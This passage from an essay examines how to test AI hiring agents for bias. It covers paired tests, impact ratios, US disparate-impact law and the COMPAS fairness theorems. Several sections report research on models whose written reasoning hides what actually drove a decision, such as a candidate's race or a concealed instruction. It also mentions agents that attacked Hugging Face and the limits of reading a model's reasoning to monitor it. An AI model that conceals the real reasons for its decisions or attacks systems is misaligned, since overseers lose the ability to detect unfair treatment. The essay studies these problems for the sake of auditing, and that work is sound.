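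Bertrand and Mullainathan couldn't send one employer the same résumé twice without arousing suspicion. But a tester can submit one file under six names to a language model with no memory of earlier calls and compare the answers directly.

But a paired test can't detect a neutral rule that harms one group. Suppose the agent rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. Changing Greg to Emily on a résumé doesn't affect the decision, because the employment gap stays the same. If such gaps are more common among women, the agent will still reject women at a higher rate. The paired test is therefore closer to a test for disparate treatment, and finding disparate impact also requires the ratio from real candidates.

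A name also suggests more than race. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked what else people and models inferred from the 30 first names, with surnames, used in their tests. Ten people and four models identified the intended race every time, but their impressions of social class also varied with race. Two of the models judged the Hispanic names to be foreign in 70 and 100 per cent of ratings, compared with at most 10 per cent for the Black and white names. A low score for a Hispanic name could therefore reflect a guess that the person is foreign. This matters when working out what the model is reacting to, though it makes little difference to an applicant who is turned down because of a name.

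### What each step of the hiring agent supplies

An impact ratio needs a denominator (everyone considered, sorted by group) and a defined outcome, and a paired test needs decisions that a tester can repeat on comparable cases. The hiring agent meets these conditions unevenly:

| Step | Denominator | Defined outcome | Repeatable, comparable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the requirements | None, since no candidate is involved yet | None | A tester can vary the manager's request, but not a candidate |
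| Searching the web | Unknown, since people the search missed leave no record | Found or not found | Hardly, without planting false profiles |
| Dropping profiles | Everyone whose profile the agent opened, if the firm keeps the log | Kept or dropped | Yes |
| Writing and answering questions | Everyone the agent wrote to | None that is obvious; the tone, accuracy and speed of the replies all matter | For the first message; after that, conversations diverge |
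| Ranking | Everyone who was interested | In the top five or not | Yes, if the other candidates stay the same |
| Booking interviews | Five people | Time and format offered | Yes, but five people are too few for a ratio |

Both measures work best at the step where the agent drops profiles, and most research on hiring by language models studies a similar step. The search may well exclude far more people, but neither measure works there.

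Even a complete log doesn't include anyone's race or sex. Employers often ask applicants to volunteer this information, and the federal approval for keeping such records under the 1978 guidelines now runs to June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). But an accountant whom the agent found and dropped never filled in a form. The firm could guess the accountant's group from their name, but the guess might be wrong. Chien and colleagues analysed 15 American enforcement actions over algorithms and listed five problems that fairness researchers ought to work on, including missing group information and investigators' limited access to the systems.

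### AgentFairBench

Most fairness benchmarks evaluate what a language model writes, but Morla and colleagues set out to evaluate its decisions. They wrote 48 fictional cases: 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 patients arriving for medical triage, where staff sort people by urgency. Each case comes in six versions, with names that suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model decides whether to advance the candidate, approve the loan or escalate the patient. It also scores candidates out of 100 and uses five-point scales for the loan's interest rate and the patient's urgency.

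Four conditions are supposed to represent increasing agency:

- The model decides directly.
- It reasons step by step before deciding.
- It plays an advocate and a sceptical reviewer and reaches a consensus between them.
- It may ask for one more piece of information before deciding.

A fifth condition controls for prompt length, since longer prompts alone might change the answers. It adds an instruction about as long as the one that asks for reasoning, without asking for any.

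In June and August 2026, Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. They tested Haiku and Llama under all five conditions in all three domains. The reported results for Sonnet and Fable cover only two conditions in hiring, direct decisions and the imagined panel. That makes 34 combinations of model, domain and condition.

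The benchmark's title describes a test of agents, but each condition is a single call to a model with a different instruction, and none runs an agent. When the model asks for more information, it gets none and decides anyway. Morla and colleagues acknowledge all this, and say that an earlier draft wrongly described the panel as two agents passing work between them. Their hiring test therefore covers roughly the step at which the hiring agent keeps or drops a profile. It can't show whether a slight preference at that step grows or fades over the next thirty steps.

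### Why six scores spread further than two

The most useful part of the paper is a correction to its first version. A model's scores vary from call to call, so a tester has to know how much of the difference between names is noise. Morla and colleagues originally measured noise as the difference between two scores for identical input, and disparity as the highest of the six groups' scores minus the lowest. The disparity figure was about 2.4 times the noise figure, which they interpreted as substantial disparity.

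But six random draws usually span a wider range than two, because each extra draw is another chance of an unusually high or low score. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two draws differ by 1.128σ on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by 2.534σ, which is 2.25 times as much. With a σ of 4 points, two runs would differ by about 4.5 points on average and the scores for six names would span about 10.1, even if the model ignored names completely. Nearly all of the original ratio of 2.4 therefore came from comparing six draws with two.

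The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. Let *p* be the chance that the model passes a certain candidate on any one call. Two calls disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and six calls don't all agree with probability 1 − *p*⁶ − (1 − *p*)⁶. For a weak candidate with a *p* of 0.1, these come to 18 and 47 per cent. A tester who found that the decision varied across six names in 47 per cent of such cases, and compared this with the 18 per cent rate at which two repeated calls disagree, might suspect discrimination where there was none.

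The remedy is to compare the spread over six names with the spread that noise alone would produce over six calls. Morla and colleagues estimated the noise from repeated calls on identical input. Of 40 sets of results, including some that the final analysis replaced, 32 exceeded the level expected from noise under the faulty comparison, but only 10 did under the corrected one. Most of those 10 involved Llama, whose outputs on identical input often varied so little that the calculation divided by a number close to zero.

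Alignment researchers could easily make this mistake. They might try six prompts on a model, report the gap between its most and least honest behaviour, and judge that gap against the difference between two identical runs. This would exaggerate the effect of the prompts by the same factor.

### Small effects in an unexpected direction

A model might also show bias without a wide spread, by marking one group down slightly but consistently. To test for this, Morla and colleagues shuffled the group labels within each case 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled group averages were at least as far apart as the real ones.

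The two tests flagged different combinations. In two, both with Llama, the scores spread wider than noise would explain, but no group consistently did better. In four others, the spread was no wider than noise would explain, but the group averages differed more than chance would explain, even after a correction for running 34 tests. All four were in hiring, two with Sonnet, one with Fable and one with Llama. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, and the typical difference between groups was 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation of scores across identical calls.

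In all four, the names suggesting white men scored lowest, the reverse of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. White men's names also scored lowest when Morla and colleagues pooled the results from 12 new hiring cases. But they used only five names per group, so one or two odd names could have affected the results, and human raters found white men's names the second hardest to pronounce of any group's. With Haiku, Black men's names scored lowest, with a gap of 4.5 points, the largest in the study, though this result just missed significance. Morla and colleagues say that the direction is the claim they would most expect a replication to overturn.

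The impact ratio fell below 0.8 in only one of the 34 combinations. Sonnet, deciding directly, advanced 50 per cent of the applications with white men's names and 64.6 per cent of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. Those rates represent 24 and 31 applications out of 48 for each group, and all the applicants were invented, so the ratio is less alarming than it would be in a large sample of real decisions.

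Disparity didn't generally rise from one condition to the next, though instructions to a single model are weak evidence about agents. Some findings of no difference are also more informative than others. Haiku approved 94 per cent of the borderline loans, so the applicant's name could make little difference. Llama's lack of a consistent difference between groups is more reassuring, because it approved only 56 per cent. A clinician who reviewed the triage cases objected that triage ranks patients rather than turning them away, so the benchmark was counting an outcome that doesn't exist in practice.

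Small samples are another limit. In hiring, the test would nearly always detect a shift in one group's scores that was 0.8 times as large as the noise, but it would miss a shift half as large as the noise about a third of the time. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 cases with three calls each. The calls cost little, since they paid about $2.20 for 1,080 calls to Haiku. Building a realistic agent, with tools that return results, would take much more work.

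### When everyone gets an answer

A selection rate can't show whether some of the people a system serves get worse service than others. If every user who asks for a program receives one, the impact ratio is a perfect 1, even if some of the programs contain many security holes.

In November 2025, the computer-security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19 per cent of tests with ordinary prompts, and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tried many such additions, and the largest of many differences will be partly due to chance. Still, a buyer in Tibet could not detect the problem by comparing acceptance rates.

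Advice can differ in the same way. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues found that models answered knowledge questions almost equally well under different personas, but their salary negotiation advice varied markedly with the description of the user. They warn that assistants with a memory already have such details about their users, even if the users don't mention them when asking for advice. An earlier audit by Haim and colleagues, summarised by Morla and colleagues, found that names associated with Black women received the least favourable advice across 42 kinds of prompt.

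Disparate impact can also arise when agents bargain for users. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had language models negotiate with each other on behalf of buyers and sellers, and some models got much better deals than others. The study didn't compare groups of users. But if the better negotiators cost more, people with less money will get worse deals even when each model treats all its users alike.

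Paired tests like OpenAI's comparison of Brian and Ashley suit these cases well, but defining the outcome is hard. A test can compare prices or count security flaws, but someone has to judge whether career advice is timid. AgentFairBench includes one measure of this kind, how often the model asks for more information before deciding. Such requests can burden even an applicant who succeeds. Haiku asked for more information on 17 per cent of the job applications with Black women's names and 8 per cent of those with white women's names, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

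Another way to define the outcome comes from the theory of fair division, where everyone receives something. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. A tester could ask whether users would prefer the answer others got to the one they were given. Letting a model judge this for them would be unwise. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about shares of pirate treasure and compared their answers with those of 150 people. The models agreed with the matching person only 55 to 67 per cent of the time, and the most advanced models did no better than the small ones.

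### American law since April 2025

The legal idea of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately shut out Black workers, and neither had much to do with doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that Congress cared about the consequences of hiring practices as well as the motives behind them. In 1991 Congress wrote a three-step test into the statute. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

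The statute is unchanged, but the federal government has largely stopped supporting this way of enforcing it. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejected disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules on federally funded programmes that December, and in June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel issued the opinion against the EEOC's interpretation. The Education Department withdrew its own rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which had pursued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its facial recognition, gave up disparate-impact cases in August, as Appel (2026) reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact*.

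The 1978 federal guidelines that set out the four-fifths rule are being withdrawn too. The government's personnel office, OPM, has removed them from its rules for federal hiring. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of them in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission has sent the proposal to the White House for review. On 8 December the commission also voted 2–1 to stop collecting large companies' annual figures on their workers' race and sex, which it had gathered since 1966, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

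The Office of Legal Counsel argued that an employer who fears liability for unequal results will start hiring by race to avoid it. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that doing so was unlawful discrimination. The danger is real, but the office's remedy is sweeping. It treats hiring practices as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. According to the Justice Department's summary, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, which a firm could say of almost any hiring agent.

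This may matter more than the loss of the ratio. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose procedure had a disparate impact was supposed to produce evidence that the procedure predicted good work. The office objected that this meant documenting 19 to 34 "essential" items, which few small firms could manage. But the requirement also gave employers a reason to find out whether their screening worked.

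The office also insists that workers prove which practice caused the disparity. That is difficult when an agent takes dozens of steps and logs them poorly. But the 1991 statute allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated, and workers rejected by agents may come to depend on that provision.

The office's opinion leaves much of the law unchanged. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). New York City still requires published impact ratios for some hiring tools. The opinion also doesn't cover age discrimination, which is one of the grounds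 in *Mobley v. Workday*. Job applicants brought that suit over automated screening, and it was pending when Chien and colleagues surveyed such cases in May 2025.

### Using the ratio without the rule

A ratio of 0.70 gives a firm as much reason to examine its agent as it did in 2024, but acting on the result is now riskier. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a facially neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, so a firm that adjusts its agent until the ratio reaches 0.8 risks being accused of it.

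The firm is safer using the ratio to find requirements that serve no purpose. Suppose the manager mildly preferred experience with one accounting package, the agent made it a requirement, and fewer women than men have used that package. The low ratio gives the firm a reason to check the requirement, but the firm can drop it because it was never a good test of an accountant.

Paired tests have lost less of their legal value because they show that a name changed a decision, which is close to the kind of discrimination the federal government still pursues. But a lawyer would have to connect the model's response to the name with the employer's intent. The office accepts statistics as one piece of evidence that an employer meant to discriminate, so a firm that saw a low ratio and did nothing might later have to explain why.

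## Testing decisions against the reasons a model gives

Bertrand and Mullainathan counted callbacks instead of asking employers for their reasons, since an employer who calls Greg and ignores Jamal can always offer one. Fairness researchers have mostly continued to compare decisions. Many language models write out a chain of thought before they decide, and alignment researchers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading it. One way to check whether the hiring agent rejected an accountant because of her name is to look for the name in its reasoning, but experiments since 2023 suggest that this check often fails where a comparison of decisions succeeds.

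### Early tests with planted cues

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by a few worked examples, arranged so that the right answer was always "(A)". On a new question, the models tended to argue for (A) without mentioning the pattern. There was a similar effect when a user suggested an answer. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills reduce the supply of nutrients, but argued that the oil breaks down and adds nutrients when the prompt favoured another answer. They also read 1,040 responses that agreed with a planted cue, and for most kinds of cue they found none that mentioned it.

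Newer models trained to reason at length acknowledge a cue's influence more often. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without such training. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. These figures depend partly on how acknowledgement is judged. Three methods of judging it, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

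Planted cues are artificial, and few people would be harmed by a model's fondness for (A). Hiring is a more realistic test.

### Résumés with a company attached

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They changed the names and pronouns on real résumés to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. When the prompt had little other context, these instructions almost eliminated the gaps between groups.

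Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. With details about Meta, the model Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 points.

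The gaps were hard to predict. When given Meta's details and allowed to answer only yes or no, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for brief reasoning first removed the gap, but asking for only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. So a firm that tests its hiring agent with a generic prompt and then adds its own careers page may be using a system it hasn't tested.

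None of the models' explanations mentioned race or gender, according to a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. Karvonen and Marks looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never acknowledged this. One of these résumés described about twenty years of military IT work. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it counted the military background and the lack of modern technology against the candidate. A manager who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to object to it.

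Some of the 63 flips may have been chance, since models often change their answers from run to run, and in those cases there was no racial influence to include in the reasoning. But chance flips decisions about equally in both directions, so it can't explain a gap of 10 points. A better objection is that the prompts contained very little information about the job. With detailed requirements, the names might have influenced the models less.

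### Editing the model's activations

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Models often represent a trait such as sex as a position along one direction in that space. The repair finds the direction and moves every candidate to the same position on it:

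1. Feed the model made-up cases about two groups, such as men and women, and average the activations for each group at each layer. Call the averages *r*₁ and *r*₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual variation (its standard deviation), and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Find how far along *u* each average lies, and take the midpoint: *b* = ½(*r*₁·*u* + *r*₂·*u*).
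4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace each activation *v* with *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

The bracket in the last step is the activation's distance from the midpoint. If the two averages lie at 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2, and an activation at 2.8 moves back by 0.8. The part of the activation at right angles to *u* doesn't change. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every layer.

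In tests on four models whose weights (the numbers set during training) are public, the repair usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also worked on anonymised résumés that mentioned an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown.

Setting the position to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting it to zero, a cruder edit, badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

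The repair also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate in the realistic setting from 53.5 to 67 per cent. An employer who applied it would interview a quarter more people without having decided to. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain a rise of 13.5 points. The largest gap between groups that they report for any combination of model and prompt is 15 points, and moving two equally large groups to a common rate between their old ones would shift the average by at most 7.5 points.

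A firm that rents a model over the internet can't edit the model's activations without the developer's help. But whoever runs the model can switch the edit on for one task and off for another. This partly answers Anthis and colleagues' objection that a lender may need a model to ignore a person's sex while a doctor needs the same model to consider it.

### Searching for unstated influences

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice. One language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might sway a decision. Another writes two versions of each application that differ in one feature, and the model under test decides on both. Arcuschin and colleagues call a feature an unverbalised bias if it meets two conditions:

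- The decisions that flip lean in one direction by more than chance would explain.
- The reasoning cites the feature as a justification in no more than 30 per cent of the flipped cases.

Suppose a tester adds fluent Spanish to 1,000 résumés. If 60 candidates pass only with the Spanish and 30 pass only without it, the acceptance rate rises by 3 percentage points. Random variation alone would split these 90 changed decisions about evenly, so a split of 60 to 30 is good evidence that Spanish affects the model's decisions. The other 910 decisions don't change, so they show no sign of influence, and it doesn't matter whether the model's reasoning mentions Spanish in those cases.

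Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, and found 52 unverbalised biases with an average effect of 3.4 points. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 read pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 per cent of the pairs where its decision changed. In one of these pairs, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. In a similar test of ethnicity, the applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. The model found the income suspicious and raised the possibility of fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but called the income strong when it described him as African American.

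Arcuschin and colleagues call a feature a "bias" if it systematically shifts decisions, whether or not the shift is unfair. Their list includes a formal writing style and, for one model, the ability to speak Spanish, which an employer could have good reason to value. All the gender biases they found favoured women, and all the racial ones favoured minorities. They suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

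Most influences did appear in the reasoning. In the loan task, 99 features had a significant effect on the model QwQ-32B, and 96 of them appeared in its reasoning often enough to count as verbalised. In one hiring test, moving a candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, and location appeared in the reasoning whenever the decision flipped. Reading the reasoning is therefore a good way to find many influences, but it misses some, including race and sex, which are central to discrimination law.

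Training in reasoning didn't help here, since QwQ-32B had three unverbalised biases, the same number as a model built on the same base without that training. The advantage that Chua and Evans found may be limited to planted cues, which are easier for a model to recognise and report. A model can also be open about its reasons and still be unfair. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5 per cent of ordinary admissions responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1, and sometimes counted an applicant's presumed ethnicity in their favour.

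To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to favour certain applicants and hide that it was doing so. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences. It also correctly excluded all 40 preferences that the model was told to state openly.

### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that researchers have been too quick to call chain-of-thought reasoning unfaithful. A few sentences can't describe everything that goes on inside a model, so an explanation that omits an influence may be incomplete rather than false. To test this, they told three small models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and sampled many responses to each question. The chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent for one model and below half for the other two. When the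 hint was a data tag or a pattern of black squares, sampling more responses hardly raised the chance of a mention.

Their distinction is sound but of little use to a firm that reads one explanation per candidate. A reader can't detect discrimination from an explanation that leaves out race, even if everything in it is true. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) more usefully distinguishes whether reasoning reflects what shaped an answer from whether a reader can use it to detect a particular behaviour. METR, for instance, learned a great deal from the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Damaging statements in a model's reasoning are worth investigating, but their absence is weak evidence of good behaviour.

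How closely a model's stated reasons match its actual decision process may depend on the task. Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model working on a hard problem may need to write down its steps, so the steps are more likely to reflect how it reached the answer. Screening a résumé takes little reasoning, and it is easy to write a plausible justification for either decision. Instructions can also affect whether the stated reasons include what influenced the answer. When Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer political questions as a Republican and conceal this, its rate of agreement with the statements changed by 23 points, and its reasoning never mentioned the role.

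Scoring a model's reasoning for bias isn't a reliable substitute for checking its decisions either. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found a correlation of less than 0.6 between bias in the reasoning and bias in the output.

### Changing the situation instead of the person

A paired test can also change something other than a person's characteristics, such as the order of two items in a question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes asking models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. As with Tamika Williams and Todd Baker, the fault is visible only when someone compares the two answers.

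The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a model called Laya chose option A with a probability of 0.83 when A meant poor people, and 0.84 when A meant rich people. A tester who used only the first order might have reported a prejudice against the poor, when the model was mostly choosing A regardless of which group it meant.

Alignment researchers already use paired tests of this kind, called intervention evaluations. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) explains that they run a question with and without some outside influence to see whether the influence changes the model's behaviour. A second model then reads the reasoning, without the final answer, and judges whether the influence shows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test with 30 responses to each version of a prompt. The model's developers selected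 the prompts using one set of responses and measured the effect using another, because prompts that stand out in the first set may do so partly by luck.

A firm could test the hiring agent the same way. It could give the agent two weeks to fill the vacancy in some runs and two days in others, and count how often the agent overstates the salary in each case. If the agent does so more often under the shorter deadline, the firm has found a risk, whether or not the agent mentions the deadline in its reasoning.

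Paired tests can also check the reasons a model does give. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote that its task was impossible and that other agents were already taking part. A tester could run four versions of the task, with the task either possible or impossible, and with or without messages from other agents. If the agent attacked just as often without the messages, the other agents' behaviour probably wasn't its reason for attacking.

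Developers can also use the pairs for training. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to give the same reasoning when a prompt contained a user's suggestion as it had given without one. The effect of such suggestions fell from 23 to 3 points. The average effect of eight other influences that weren't in the training fell from 43 to 27. But the order of two options swayed the model almost as much as before, so developers can't rely on this training to remove influences that nobody has tested.

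### Unimagined features and rare acts

A paired test can only find an influence that a person or model has thought of. The tester also has to change the feature being tested without changing anything else that matters. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 167 of the 257 features proposed for hiring because the two versions of the résumé differed in other ways. One of these was age, since adding jobs from twenty years ago makes a candidate look more experienced as well as older, so their hiring results don't measure age discrimination. The effect of a situation can be even harder to isolate. For instance, making an impossible task possible also changes the work the agent has to do.

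The outcome must also be countable. A tester can easily count accepted and rejected applications, but deciding whether a candidate was misled takes judgement. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that a tester could use a judge's rating instead, though the result would then depend on how good the judge is. An agent may also take a different route each run, so the tester has to decide which acts to count and may overlook the one that matters.

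Rare acts are the most expensive to test. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Detecting that a tight deadline doubles that rate takes about 235,000 runs with the tight deadline and as many with a looser one, for an 80 per cent chance of success at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Arcuschin and colleagues could afford 2.29 million test responses because each cost about a sixth of a cent. If one run of an agent cost a dollar, the deadline test would cost about $470,000.

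Some acts are rare only because the situation that prompts them is rare. Most of the agents that found the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a tester who gave agents impossible tasks and a shared message board might have seen the behaviour within a few runs. But OpenAI had not planned for the tasks to be impossible or for the agents to share a message board.

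## What the impossibility theorems of fairness imply for alignment

Better testing can't settle every dispute about fairness, because two sound measures of the same decisions can support opposite conclusions. This happened with COMPAS in 2016, and within a year researchers had proved that no program short of a perfect predictor could have satisfied both sides. Alignment researchers have since proved their own impossibility theorems, which have little in common with the fairness theorems except the method of naming several things people want and proving that they conflict.

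### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), reporters obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked whether police arrested each defendant again within two years. They counted a new arrest as reoffending, and any score above 4 as a prediction of it. Their counts cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

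| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Scored above 4, among those who didn't reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored 4 or below, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those scored above 4 | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who didn't reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a high score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS and later rebranded as Equivant, replied that the scores were equally accurate for both races. About six in ten defendants with high scores reoffended, whether Black or white. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company also objects that the reporters ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending.

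The reporters had in effect tested for equalised odds and the company for the simple form of calibration, and the same table supports both claims.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with one equation, which holds for any group and any program that labels people as high or low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

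- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share who reoffend among those labelled high risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share labelled low risk among those who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share labelled high risk among those who don't reoffend.

The equation comes from counting people. If the base rate is 50 per cent, 500 of 1,000 defendants reoffend. With an FNR of 0.4, the program labels 300 of them high risk. With a PPV of 0.6, those 300 are 60 per cent of everyone labelled high risk, so the program also gives that label to 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 40 per cent.

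A second group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 30 per cent and the same PPV and FNR. The program labels 180 of the 300 reoffenders high risk, along with 120 of the 700 others, so the false positive rate is 17 per cent. The label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the program identifies the same share of reoffenders. Yet people who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labeled high risk if they belong to the first group.

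The equation also shows how much of the gap in Broward County came from the base rates. If COMPAS's PPV and FNR for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, its false positive rate would still have been 38 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

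- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30 per cent reoffend.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three, though a judge would learn nothing from that score about any one defendant.

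The theorem holds because calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*. If reoffenders score *x* on average and everyone else scores *y*, then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which gives *y* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*). With *x* at 0.6 in both groups, *y* is 0.4 when the base rate is 50 per cent and 0.17 when it is 30 per cent. *x* and *y* can each be the same across groups with different base rates only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument doesn't depend on using a computer, so the theorem also applies to judges who estimate risk in their heads.

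### Choosing between the criteria

Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend a criterion. Chouldechova suggested looking at how the label affects people. Suppose a high-risk label means a year in jail and a low-risk label means none, and the false positive rate is 40 per cent in one group and 17 per cent in another. People who wouldn't have reoffended then spend an average of 2.7 months longer in jail if they belong to the first group. A court that uses scores this way has good reason to care about false positives. But some probation services use risk scores to decide who gets help, and then the worse error may be to miss someone who needs it, as it was with the health algorithm.

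Another response is to satisfy the fairness criteria only approximately. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS could have had the same error rates for both races if 70 per cent of high-scoring Black defendants had reoffended, compared with 59 per cent of white ones. Some courts might tolerate that difference. Chouldechova points out that even small departures from equal PPV allow a wide range of error rates, and that a court could choose among them by setting a different cut-off for each group. But that would be disparate treatment, because defendants with the same score could get different labels on account of race.

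Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the three gaps between groups shrink towards zero, either prediction must become nearly perfect or the groups' base rates must become nearly equal. Before making their stronger claim about language models, Anthis and colleagues say that such criteria can't be met together "even to an approximation". That is true only of very close approximations.

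Statistics can't determine which errors matter most, so someone still has to decide. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and cites estimates that wrongly labelling a reoffender low risk costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as the opposite mistake. A court that picks a figure from that range is making a political choice about how many people to detain needlessly to prevent one crime.

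The base rates are disputable too, because arrests are a proxy for crime. American police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in figures Chouldechova cites. The theorems take the difference in base rates as given, but a city can try to reduce any part of it that comes from uneven policing.

### Eckersley on objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, mentions the two fairness results in one sentence, as a sign that conflicts of this kind aren't confined to questions of happiness. The theorems that do the work come from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts from a population of very happy people that seems at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely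 worth living. It then changes that population in three steps:

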